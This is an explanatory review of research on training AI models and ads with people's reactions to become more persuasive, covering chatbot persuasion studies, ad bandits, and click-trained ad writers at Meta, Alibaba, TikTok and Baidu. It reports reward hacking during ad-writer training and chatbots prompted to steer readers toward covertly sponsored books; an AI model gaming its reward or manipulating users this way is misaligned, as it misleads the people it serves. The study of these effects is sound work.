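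The researchers also estimated the effect of using every method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of chatbot, prompt, personal information and training, and used it to pick the 500 conversations it expected to be most persuasive. To avoid selecting conversations for lucky results, they predicted each one's effect using a version of the model fitted to other data. The selected conversations had an effect of 15.9pp, compared with 9.4pp for the average conversation. Among people who had started out opposed to the position, the effect was 26.1pp. These effects are large, but they combine the gains from feedback, a better model and a better prompt.

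### Does it help to know the person?

Besides teaching a model what works in general, people's data can tell it whom it is talking to. The researchers tried this kind of personalization in three ways. In the first experiment, they put the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it into the prompt. They also included personal details in the conversations that the Llama models imitated, and gave the reward model details such as age, education, party and political knowledge. On average, personalization added 0.43pp (0.22 to 0.64pp), and no version added as much as 1pp.

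The gains from personal details were largest for Llama models whose replies the reward model had selected, at about 0.9pp, compared with 0.25pp for the same models without persuasion training. That would make sense if a model must be trained on people's reactions before it can use their personal details. However, the intervals for the larger gains only just exclude zero, and the commercial models with a reward model showed no clear benefit from personal details.

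Tailoring an argument to the reader can only help if different arguments work on different people. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their results as support for theories in which people respond to persuasion in broadly similar ways. If they are right, what a model learned from one group's feedback would mostly carry over to others, and a detailed file on each voter would be less useful than a large number of measured reactions from anyone willing to take part.

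### Facts, true and false

The researchers explain a model's persuasiveness mainly by its information density, the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect 0.30 percentage points larger. They estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between the conditions they tested, and 75% among the commercial models.

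The number of claims can't fully explain how persuasive a model is. The information prompt produced more claims, but it also told models to build a logical case and correct misconceptions. In the third experiment, telling people that others like them already agreed produced about 12 claims per conversation, against 4 for the basic prompt, yet was 0.91 percentage points less persuasive. Claims about what other people think can be checked, but they evidently do little to change minds.

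Information density also explains less of the reward model's success than the researchers' account suggests. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30pp per claim, that accounts for about 0.35pp of the 2.32pp gain, or 15%. The source of the rest is unclear. People who talked to these models reported learning more, by about three points on a 100-point scale, so the reward model may have favoured claims that were less familiar or more relevant to them, as well as more claims. If so, a prompt asking for more facts would not reproduce the reward model's full effect.

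The extra persuasion came with some loss of accuracy. An AI fact-checker with access to web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings also tracked those of human professionals. The size of the loss depended on how the models had become more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama models | −2.2pp |
| Reward model, commercial models in the third experiment | −0.3pp (not significant) |
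| Information prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% to 62% |
| Newer rather than older GPT-4o | −12.5pp |
| Imitation training, Llama models | +4.9pp |

Training on people's reactions therefore reduced accuracy much less than the information prompt or whatever OpenAI changed in GPT-4o. Imitation improved accuracy, perhaps because roughly three-quarters of the conversations eligible as examples came from the older GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the Llama models. Accuracy fell most when the methods were combined. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

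The models may not have persuaded people by misleading them. In one condition, the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a mild test, because the instruction did not make the model much less accurate. In a second analysis, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive, and in some of the data they were less so. AISI suggests that a model producing many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and falls back on weaker material. If so, a model with better sources could be just as persuasive while making fewer false claims.

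### Training on likes and on ratings

Other researchers have also trained models on people's reactions, but their results are harder to compare with the effect of scale. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2025) collected 1.57 million pairs of tweets with similar content but different numbers of likes, each pair posted by the same company account within 45 days. They then trained small models to turn the less popular tweet into something like the more popular one. Adding AI-written explanations of why one tweet had done better improved the results further. They report that their models outperformed others 13 to 100 times larger, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

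This supports the idea that targeted training can make up for a large difference in model size. Most models without the training were barely better than chance at predicting which of two messages would do better, so the likes apparently contained information that general training had not taught them. But the data came from Twitter users reacting to marketing, and nobody asked whether they had changed their minds. Nobody assigned the tweets at random either, so one may have done better because a popular account happened to share it. The researchers tested the models' rewrites by comparing them with the tweets that had actually done better and by having AI and human judges assess them. The results of these tests can't be converted into percentage points of opinion change.

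*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also made small models more persuasive. However, the listener was another AI, and the trained models were still less persuasive than frontier models.

The most recent experiment did measure opinions. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 American adults read texts on ten issues, including whether Washington, DC and Puerto Rico should become states and whether to keep the penny. Participants rated their agreement before and after each text. One group read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and the other three read texts from successive stages of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

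1. The researchers trained the model on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive.
2. They trained it to imitate arguments from a collection that Anthropic had published.
3. They gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had moved earlier readers further, a method called preference optimization.

Imitation made the model more persuasive, by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage. Preference optimization added only 0.03, which was not significant.

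This looks like the reverse of the Levers result, where imitation failed and learning from measured reactions worked, but the two kinds of imitation were different. The second stage did not select the most successful arguments, so the model learned to write arguments without learning from how people had reacted to them. That stage also started from a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which left more room for improvement than a model that could already hold a persuasive conversation. Only the third stage used measured reactions to decide what the model learned, and its gain was close to zero.

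That is weak evidence against the feedback route. With about 175 people in each group, a real gain of up to about 0.24 standard deviations could have gone unnoticed. The third stage also reused arguments from the second, so it added little new information. Another reason for doubt is that GPT-4's texts, though tailored to each reader, moved people no more on average than the neutral ones did, whereas messages from GPT-4-Turbo clearly moved readers in the earlier single-message study. In a supplementary analysis by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4's texts moved readers more than the neutral ones at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with equal averages. They had not preregistered the study, and their data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis.

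## How much do ad tests and bandit algorithms gain by picking the best message?

An advertiser can learn from people's reactions without training a model, by testing several ads and running the one that works best. Companies and political campaigns do this routinely, and their records show how much they gain from it. The gain depends on how much the ads differ in effectiveness, how accurately the advertiser can measure those differences and how many ads it tests.

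### From A/B tests to bandits

An A/B test splits people into groups at random, so the groups are alike on average. If the test is large enough, the advertiser can attribute any difference in clicks to the ads. The advertiser then shows the winning ad to everyone.

Knowing when to stop an ad test is difficult. While the test runs, much of the audience sees an inferior ad. Stopping early reduces that exposure but makes it more likely that the winner came out ahead by chance. The best length depends on how much the ads differ in effectiveness, which the advertiser doesn't know beforehand.

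A bandit algorithm shifts traffic gradually instead of all at once. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is one of the simplest. Suppose an advertiser has three ads, one of them new:

| Ad | Views | Clicks | Estimated click rate | Chance of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 30 | 3.1% | about 6% |
| B | 1,000 | 40 | 4.1% | about 54% |
| C | 100 | 3 | 3.9% | about 40% |

The algorithm repeats four steps:

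1. Keep a distribution for each ad, which gives more weight to the click rates that fit its record better. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters are the number of clicks plus one and the number of views without a click plus one. Ad B has Beta(41, 961), a narrow hump around 4%. Ad C has Beta(4, 98), which has nearly the same average but is three times as wide.
2. When a visitor arrives, draw one click rate at random from each distribution. The draws might be 3.4% for A, 3.8% for B and 5.1% for C.
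3. Show the ad with the highest draw, in this case C.
4. Update that ad's distribution. If the visitor clicks, C moves to Beta(5, 98), and if not, to Beta(4, 99).

The algorithm therefore shows each ad with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Ad C gets about 40% of the traffic because 100 views leave its click rate very uncertain. If C is worse than B, more views will narrow C's distribution around a lower rate, and C will rarely produce the highest draw.

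Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, used simulations to measure how much adaptive design helps. Each simulated experiment tested nine messages on 1,000 people, who arrived in ten batches. They counted how often the experiments identified the best message.

| Success rates of the nine messages | Thompson sampling | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| One at 20%, eight at 10% | 96.8% | 90.9% |
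| One at 20%, one at 18%, seven at 10% | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| One at 11%, eight at 10% | 19.3% | 18.0% |

The bandit did better in all three cases, but by eight points at most. In the last case, both methods did little better than a random guess, which would be right 11% of the time. But a wrong choice matters little there because the messages are almost equally good.

Bandits can also mislead when people's behaviour changes during the test. Suppose two ads are equally good, and a sale raises everyone's click rate from 2% in the first week to 4% in the second. Each ad gets 1,000 views in the first week, and by luck A gets 24 clicks and B gets 16. The algorithm then gives A 1,800 of the second week's 2,000 views. At 4% each, A finishes with 96 clicks from 2,800 views (3.4%) and B with 24 from 1,200 (2.0%), so A looks 70% better than B even though they are equally good. EGAP's *10 Things to Know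 About Adaptive Experimental Design* recommends assigning some people by fixed odds throughout the test, so that researchers can detect this bias and correct for it.

### Twelve ads for a bank

Schwartz, Bradlow and Fader (2017), in *Customer Acquisition via Display Advertising Using Multi-Armed Bandit Experiments*, tried Thompson sampling in a live campaign for a large American bank. The campaign ran for 62 days in the summer of 2012 and delivered more than 750 million ad views. It used 12 banner ads, with four designs in three sizes each. The researchers counted how many viewers applied for a savings account.

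For 80% of the views, the algorithm changed the mix of designs on each website about once a week. The other 20% were a control group, in which all the designs appeared equally often. An ad that works on one website may fail on another, so the researchers estimated how well each ad did on each site. Where a site had little data, their model pulled its estimates towards the average for all sites.

The algorithm brought in 8% more customers per view than equal rotation. The researchers estimated that this meant about 240 extra customers, at no extra cost to the bank because it had already bought the views. The result is imprecise despite the 750 million views, because only about four views in a million led to an application. The control group would have produced roughly 650 applications, which gives the 8% a rough 95% interval of −1% to 18%.

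The researchers then used the campaign's data to simulate other ways of choosing ads. The table shows the gain in customers over equal rotation.

| Rule | One choice of ad for all sites | Separate choice for each site |
|---|---|---|
| Test for one week, then show only the winner | +2% | +10% |
| Test for six weeks, then show only the winner | +2% | +7% |
| Thompson sampling | +3% | +10% |
| Always show the current leader | +3% | +14% |
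| Know the best ad from the start | – | +36% |

In these simulations, the choice of algorithm mattered less than whether each site got its own ad. Testing for one week and then switching to the winner did as well as Thompson sampling, partly because a fifth of all views came in the first week. But an advertiser would not know in advance that one week was long enough.

The 36% in the last row is the most that any rule could have gained from these 12 ads, and it is probably too high. The simulation treats each ad's observed success rate on a site as its true rate. In 200 of the 532 combinations of site, size and design, nobody applied for an account, so one lucky application could make a design look like the best on that site. The same problem may exaggerate the gains from rules that choose separately for each site, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that their simulation may favour such rules.

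In another test, algorithms that maximised clicks instead of applications would have gained the bank about 10% fewer customers. Click rates and application rates were almost uncorrelated across the 532 combinations.

### An archive of 617 political ads

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which the company Swayable tested candidate videos for American campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The study included every test that met its criteria, so campaigns could not hide their failures. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests, but its agreement with the academics let them publish whatever they found.

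Respondents watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about smoking. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. All the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans.

To learn how much the ads really differed, the researchers had to remove the effect of chance. Ten identical ads, each shown to a few hundred people, would still get ten different results. The researchers estimated how much of the variation between ads came from chance in this way and attributed the remainder to true differences. Their estimates, in percentage points on a 100-point scale, are:

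| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly congressional and state races | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| 2020, the same kinds of race | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The text of the original article rounds the first standard deviation to 1.5, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4. The middle standard deviation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.85.

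These differences are small in absolute terms but large compared with the average effect. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the ads' effects was about half the average effect, averaging over all the elections and two outcomes, vote choice and how favourably people saw the candidate. An ad one standard deviation above average is therefore about 50% more persuasive than the average ad. For vote choice alone in 2020, the standard deviation was closer to 40% of the average effect.

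Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign to estimate what ad testing is worth. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained, an ad costs $15,000 to produce, and each survey respondent costs $2.50. In the simulation, a campaign that tested its ads did best by spending 10 to 13% of its media budget on producing and testing them.

| Media budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
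|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

The larger campaign has five times the money but gains almost ten times as many extra votes from testing, because it can afford to make and test more ads and it shows the winner to more people. The researchers conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections. Feedback therefore helps the better-funded side more, even when the method is simple and any campaign can hire a company to apply it.

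The simulated gains depend on two assumptions. The first is that the standard deviation of the ads' effects is half their average effect. Testing would be worth less if it were 40%, as it was for vote choice in 2020. The second is that ads that do better in a survey also do better on television by the same proportion. The researchers know of no test of this.

### Can experts pick the winner without a test?

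Campaigns wouldn't need to test ads if they could tell which ones were good by looking at them. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants record features that matter in theories of persuasion, such as whether an ad was negative, gave facts about the candidate, used a testimonial or was meant to make viewers angry. The researchers then looked for features that went with larger effects.

Almost no ad feature consistently predicted success. Only one of 39 comparisons showed a feature predicting success in the same direction in every set of elections where it was tested. Pushier ads made viewers more favourable to the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not consistently change how people intended to vote. The main features together explained up to 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice within a set of elections (this figure also comes from the errata), but in one set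 they explained none.

Experience does not seem to help much either. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work in politics to predict the effects of campaign messages. The 1,524 practitioners did barely better than chance, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge*. They were also no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of the 172 messages, which covered 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

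Experts did better in another study. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. Academics and behavioural science practitioners made more accurate forecasts than laypeople, and the forecasts were correlated with the real effects, but all the groups overestimated how well the messages would work. The study covered only seven messages on one subject, so it is weaker evidence about whether experts can choose well in general than the results for the 172 political messages.

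If experts can't reliably pick the best ad, a campaign has to test its ads, and the tests are useful only if the winner keeps its lead afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, and found that ads that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time. Other winners lose their lead when retested. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a second test of a COVID-19 message that had done well in a study about two weeks earlier. Conditions were nearly identical, but this time the message was not significantly better than a standard one. The researchers suggest that the earlier success may have been a false positive, or that people's views of the pandemic had settled in the meantime.

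### The limits of selection

A formula gives both the gain to expect from picking a winner and the amount by which its test result will mislead. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ads' true effects and s the typical error in measuring one ad. (In the earlier formula for re-ranking a chatbot's drafts, s stood for the spread between drafts.) The formula assumes that the effects and the errors both follow bell curves. It takes three steps to derive:

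1. Measured effects vary more than true ones, because they include the error. Their standard deviation is √(σ² + s²).
2. The best of K ads therefore appears to beat the average by √(σ² + s²) × m(K), where m(K) is the bell-curve multiplier from the re-ranking formula, 1.54 for 10 ads and 2.51 for 100.
3. Only a share of that lead is real. On average, the share is σ² ÷ (σ² + s²), the part of the variation in measured effects that comes from true differences.

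Multiplying the apparent lead by the real share gives:

expected gain = σ² ÷ √(σ² + s²) × m(K)

If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1pp, the gains are:

| Error in measuring each ad | Best of 10 ads | Best of 100 ads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54pp | 2.51pp |
| 1pp | 1.09pp | 1.77pp |
| 3pp | 0.49pp | 0.79pp |

With an error of 1pp, the best of ten ads appears to be 2.18pp better than average, and half of that lead is real. With an error of 3pp, it appears to be 4.87pp better, but only a tenth of that lead is real. A noisier test therefore makes the winner look better even though its real lead is smaller. Advertisers who report the winner's score from the test that selected it will overstate the gain. They can avoid this by testing the winner on new people.

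As with a chatbot's drafts, each extra ad adds less than the last. Even with perfect measurement, testing 100 ads instead of 10 adds 0.97pp, and testing 1,000 instead of 100 adds another 0.73pp. If the number of respondents is fixed, testing more ads can even reduce the gain. For example, if a campaign can measure ten ads with an error of 1pp each, spreading the same respondents over 100 ads raises the error to about 3.2pp and lowers the expected gain from 1.09pp to 0.76pp. Bandits are most useful in this situation because they soon stop assigning respondents to the weakest ads.

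The archive provides realistic values for σ. A campaign that chose from ten ads, measuring each with an error of 1pp, could expect to gain about 1.8pp at the 2018 spread but only 0.3pp and 0.2pp at the two 2020 spreads. With perfect measurement, the gains would be 2.2, 0.7 and 0.5pp.

These numbers are for voting intentions, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.59pp that a tenfold increase in computation adds to a chatbot's effect on policy opinions. In relative terms, the chosen ad would be about 20 to 80% more persuasive than the average one, while ten times the computation would make a leading chatbot of early 2025 about 15% more persuasive (1.59 ÷ 10.6). This comparison probably overstates the advantage of selection. Campaign ads have small effects, so even a small gain is a large percentage, and ads that people made separately may differ more than a single model's drafts.

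### Better candidates

In the Senate simulation, making one more video costs as much as surveying 6,000 people, so the campaign has a reason to produce few ads. A language model can write messages for almost nothing, so nearly the whole budget can go to testing them. But extra messages help only if they differ in persuasiveness, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models' drafts are too similar. Testing 50 candidate ads live, as the Meta system does, also helps only if the ads differ in persuasiveness.

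Writing new ads based on the winner can get around this limit. Suppose a campaign tests ten ads in each of five rounds, modelling each new batch on the last winner, with σ and s both at 1pp. If each new batch is on average as good as the last winner really was, and varies as much as the first batch did, every round adds 1.09pp, for a total of about 5.4pp. Testing all 50 ads in a single round would use the same number of respondents and gain about 1.6pp.

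The 5.4pp estimate is optimistic. A copy of a successful ad will usually keep only part of its advantage, because the writer doesn't know exactly what made it work. The batches may become more alike from round to round, which leaves less to choose from. There is also a limit to how much ads can persuade voters.

How much of the advantage carries over depends on whether the writer can learn general lessons from past tests. The political archive gives some reason to doubt that it can, since the features that predicted success in one set of elections often failed to do so in another. A writer trained on the 2018 results might have learned habits that were useless by 2020 and needed fresh reactions to correct them. But the research assistants recorded fairly crude features and often disagreed about the subjective ones, such as how pushy an ad was. A model that learned from the full text of many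 more ads might find patterns they missed.

Standard bandit algorithms do not create messages. Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest, as a challenge for future work, designing an algorithm that can detect when all the current messages are weak and signal that new ones are needed. A language model could then write them, and Meta has trained one on click data to write better ads.

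## What happened when Meta trained an ad writer on clicks?

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new versions of the text in a Facebook ad. Advertisers can run up to five versions, and can edit the suggestions or ignore them. When Meta launched the tool in November 2023, it ran on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had learned by imitating rewrites from the 70-billion-parameter version. Meta later added rewrites by human contractors to the training data. The model learned from these examples how a tidy ad reads, but not which ads people click on. Jiang and colleagues trained the improved imitation model further on click data, called the result AdLlama, and compared the two on live ads.

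### Turning clicks into a reward

An ad's click-through rate depends on its words, picture, audience and product. To isolate the effect of the words, Jiang and colleagues used ads where the advertiser had submitted several texts and changed nothing else. People had written all of these texts, because the data came from an older tool without AI. The researchers paired the texts and counted the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. They kept only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views, which left about 7 million pairs.

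They then trained a reward model to give every text a score, using this formula:

probability that text A beats text B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the texts that won. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the model doesn't have to predict the click-through rate itself. The researchers also tried a model that did predict it, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

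On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of its errors come from noise in the data. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.3% and 3.0%, the better one will be ahead after 2,000 views each only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong on about 30% of such pairs. The older tool also looks for the most engaging text as it delivers the ads, so the two texts in a pair may not have reached the same people.

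### Training the writer

During reinforcement learning, the model read an advertiser's text, x, and wrote a new version, y. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the model's weights to raise its average score after two penalties:

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's word probabilities differ from those of a reference model. The last term penalizes length by counting the tokens in the new text, because without it the model tended to write ads that were too long. The constants β and α set the weights of the two penalties.

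A judge that is right only 57% of the time can still improve a writer, because training averages its scores over many texts and random errors mostly cancel out. But the writer learns to exploit errors the judge makes consistently, which researchers call reward hacking. The drift penalty limits this by keeping the writer's text close to the kind it produced before.

Even with the penalty, after a certain number of training steps the scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a small number of human judgments and a second reward model, trained on different data, to pick a saved version of the model.

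### The trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or twice the estimate.

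These figures adjust for each advertiser's industry, budget, earlier click-through rate and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative gain of 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, although they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. The additional versions also make it harder to tell what caused the extra clicks. Meta's delivery system shows versions that do well more often, so an advertiser who supplies more versions benefits from this selection even if the average text is no better.

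The click-through rate also covers every ad an advertiser created during the trial to prompt an immediate response, including ads with no AI text. Only about a quarter of the advertisers had created an AI-written ad before the trial. If many of the ads in the trial contained no AI text, the effect on those that did would be larger than 6.7%. The trial is therefore a better measure of the tool's value to an advertiser than of how much more appealing the model's writing became.

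The trial is still good evidence that reactions from very many people can improve a small model in the field, because the control group had a model of the same size with the same earlier training. The trial doesn't compare feedback with scale, because no advertiser received a larger model, such as the 70-billion-parameter one that had supplied the rewrites for imitation. Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy for conversions (purchases and similar actions), which they found too rare and noisy to train on.

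### Letting the model test its own ads

AdLlama learned from texts that people had written, so its training data contained no reactions to the kinds of ad only a model would write. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Alibaba team collected customers' reactions to its model's own writing. The 7-billion-parameter model writes product titles for a shopping platform. The team generated a million titles for 200,000 products and ran them alongside the human-written titles for two weeks. It then used the titles that beat the human version as training examples.

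Many products had few views, so some titles won by luck. The researchers ran the same test at the same time on a second, identical group of customers, and gave a pair full weight only if the same title won in both. Larger wins also counted for more. They then tested several versions of the writer on a million new products:

| How the model wrote titles | Clicks compared with human titles |
|---|---|
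| Simple prompt | −9.83% |
| Copying the style of a high-quality title | −0.6% |
| Imitating the titles that won by most | +0.92% |
| Preference optimization, all pairs equal | +3.48% |
| Preference optimization, weighted pairs | +4.76% |

Giving the model a good title to copy removed most of its disadvantage against human writers, and training it on clicks then put it ahead of them. But after Alibaba extended the system to all its traffic, the gain was 1.11%, less than a quarter of the gain in the trial. Revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%.

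TikTok's system, described in *AgenticGen*, produces whole videos. For each ad, an 8-billion-parameter model chooses from more than a dozen strategies, such as changing the music or remixing clips, and then writes instructions for video software. TikTok collected feedback by showing viewers one of 12 videos for the same product at random, which avoids the uneven delivery that may have affected Meta's data. A reward model trained on a million pairs of videos from a month of logs picked the winner 61% of the time, compared with 53% for a model trained on human judgments of video quality. That fits the finding that political professionals are poor at predicting which messages will work.

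Training on this feedback raised the click-through rate by 2.72% over the imitation version. The imitation version had beaten TikTok's older, manually configured system by 3.48%, by copying a 235-billion-parameter model and combining steps that had been separate. The feedback therefore added slightly less than those two changes had.

Neither company describes showing users the trained model's ads to collect data for another round of training. Baidu, the Chinese search company, comes closer to a continuous loop. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Baidu model that writes search ad descriptions and is trained with rewards from a click predictor. Baidu updates the predictor every day from live logs, but the paper doesn't describe retraining the ad-writing model every day. In a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers, the system raised ad revenue by 0.74% (95% interval: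 0.13 to 1.40%). Baidu's previous model was already trained on predicted clicks, so this small gain doesn't measure the full value of click training.

### Do more clicks mean more purchases?

TikTok trained mainly on clicks, but the share of clicks that led to a conversion also rose, by 2.63%. Combined with the increase in clicks, this means about 5.4% more conversions per view. This suggests that clicks were a reasonable proxy for conversions, at least for the products in this test. In the 2012 bank campaign, however, ads that drew more clicks did not tend to bring in more customers.

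In *RELATE*, another Baidu team (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter ad writer, with rewards from a model that predicts clicks and conversions together. In live tests, the writer produced 9.19% more conversions per view than Baidu's old production model. A version trained only to imitate good ads, many of them chosen for their clicks, produced 5.25% more than the old model, so reinforcement learning added about 3.7% (1.0919 ÷ 1.0525).

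The researchers also trained versions with different rewards and compared them at the same point in training:

| What the reward included | Predicted conversions per view | Diversity score | Accuracy, relevance and compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Length, format and conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| The full set of rewards | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

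Adding conversions to the reward made the predicted rate three and a half times as high, but the ads became more alike and less accurate, relevant and compliant. Some of the rise was probably reward hacking, since the same kind of predictor was used for both the reward and the result. With the full set of rewards, the writer kept less than a quarter of the predicted gain. Baidu therefore achieved its live gain of 9.19% after ruling out many of the texts that its predictor scored highest.

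Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of the same conflict. One draft for a seller of electric pianos advertised free shipping, which the seller had not offered. In their system, other models check each draft against the advertiser's page and explain what is wrong, and the writer then revises it. Between the second-to-last draft and the final one, the share of faithful descriptions rose from 80% to 87%, while the predicted click-through rate fell from 12.5% to 12.4%.

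### Guiding a writer without retraining it

Meta has also used click-type data to guide a language model without changing its weights. In the main experiment of *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, 5.1 million people each received one of 50 promotional emails, 10 written by humans and 40 by AI. The best AI email had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. In two smaller experiments, the gains were 46.7% and 36.2%.

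These gains are the largest in this group of studies, but they come from comparing the best of many AI texts with the best of a few human ones. AI wrote all of the top six emails, which would happen about 24% of the time even if the two groups were equally good. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human one, so the typical AI email was not clearly better. The experiment also had no AI emails written without guidance, so it can't show how much the past data contributed.

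The email that the ranking model scored highest finished 43rd out of 50. The model's top 30 included five of the six emails that beat every human-written one, so it was useful for deciding what to test but not for picking a winner. Separately, the researchers had the language model revise its texts up to three times and scored them with an independent model trained on other experiments. The first revision helped, but the next two erased more than half of the improvement. Repeated revision against a fixed judge soon leads to reward hacking, which is a reason to collect new reactions between rounds.

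### Trained writers against larger models

Wei and colleagues come closest to comparing click training with general capability. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detailed instructions and examples and had it write the same ad descriptions as Baidu's writer, which is built on an open 30-billion-parameter model. Gemini's descriptions had a predicted click-through rate of 7.1%, against 12.4% for Baidu's. Asking Gemini to criticise and improve its own work did not help (6.9%).

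The gap is wide, but no user saw Gemini's descriptions in this comparison. A predictor judged them instead. It had learned from Baidu's click logs in the same way as the predictor used to train Baidu's writer, which gave that writer an advantage. Chen and colleagues measured real clicks, and their untrained model did badly, but it had only 7 billion parameters.

### Advertising inside chatbots

Microsoft has tested a system that chooses ads to show during conversations with an assistant. Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AdsWorldEngine* that the system raised revenue per thousand by 22% and the share of occasions with ads by 74%. It selects existing ads rather than writing them, and it learned from human labels, not clicks, when an ad is appropriate and relevant. Much of the extra revenue may come from showing ads more often.

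A chatbot could instead write the promotion into its answer and learn from how users respond. *LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly updates a click predictor on the chatbot's latest answers, then uses the predictor to train the chatbot. But another language model simulates the users, so the system doesn't learn from real people's reactions.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested promotion by chatbots on real people. In the study, 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On a search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of readers chose one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot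 to promote them, it rose to 61.2%. Warning readers and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The books were free, so steering readers to a different one mattered less than it would in a real purchase. The researchers found no significant differences between the five frontier models they used, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They only prompted these models, so the 34-point gap between listing books and promoting them required no training on shoppers' reactions.

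## How many people does it take to learn what persuades?

Meta trained its ad writer on clicks because purchases were too rare and noisy to learn from. Lewis and Rao (2015) measured that noise in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, using 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 10% and an interval that wide can't tell whether it lost 40% of its money or made 60%.

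The estimates are imprecise because most customers buy nothing in a given fortnight, while a few spend a great deal. The standard deviation of a customer's spending was typically about ten times the average. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), the researchers work through a typical retail campaign:

1. The campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit.
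2. To make a 25% return, the retailer has to earn $0.14 × 1.25 = $0.175 per person, which takes $0.35 in extra sales.
3. During the campaign, the average person spends $7, with a standard deviation of $75. The ads therefore have to shift spending by 0.35 ÷ 75 = 0.0047 standard deviations.
4. With a million people in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 75 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ $0.11. The effect is 3.3 times as large, so the retailer will probably detect it. With 100,000 people in each group, the effect is about the same size as the standard error, and the retailer will miss it 74% of the time.

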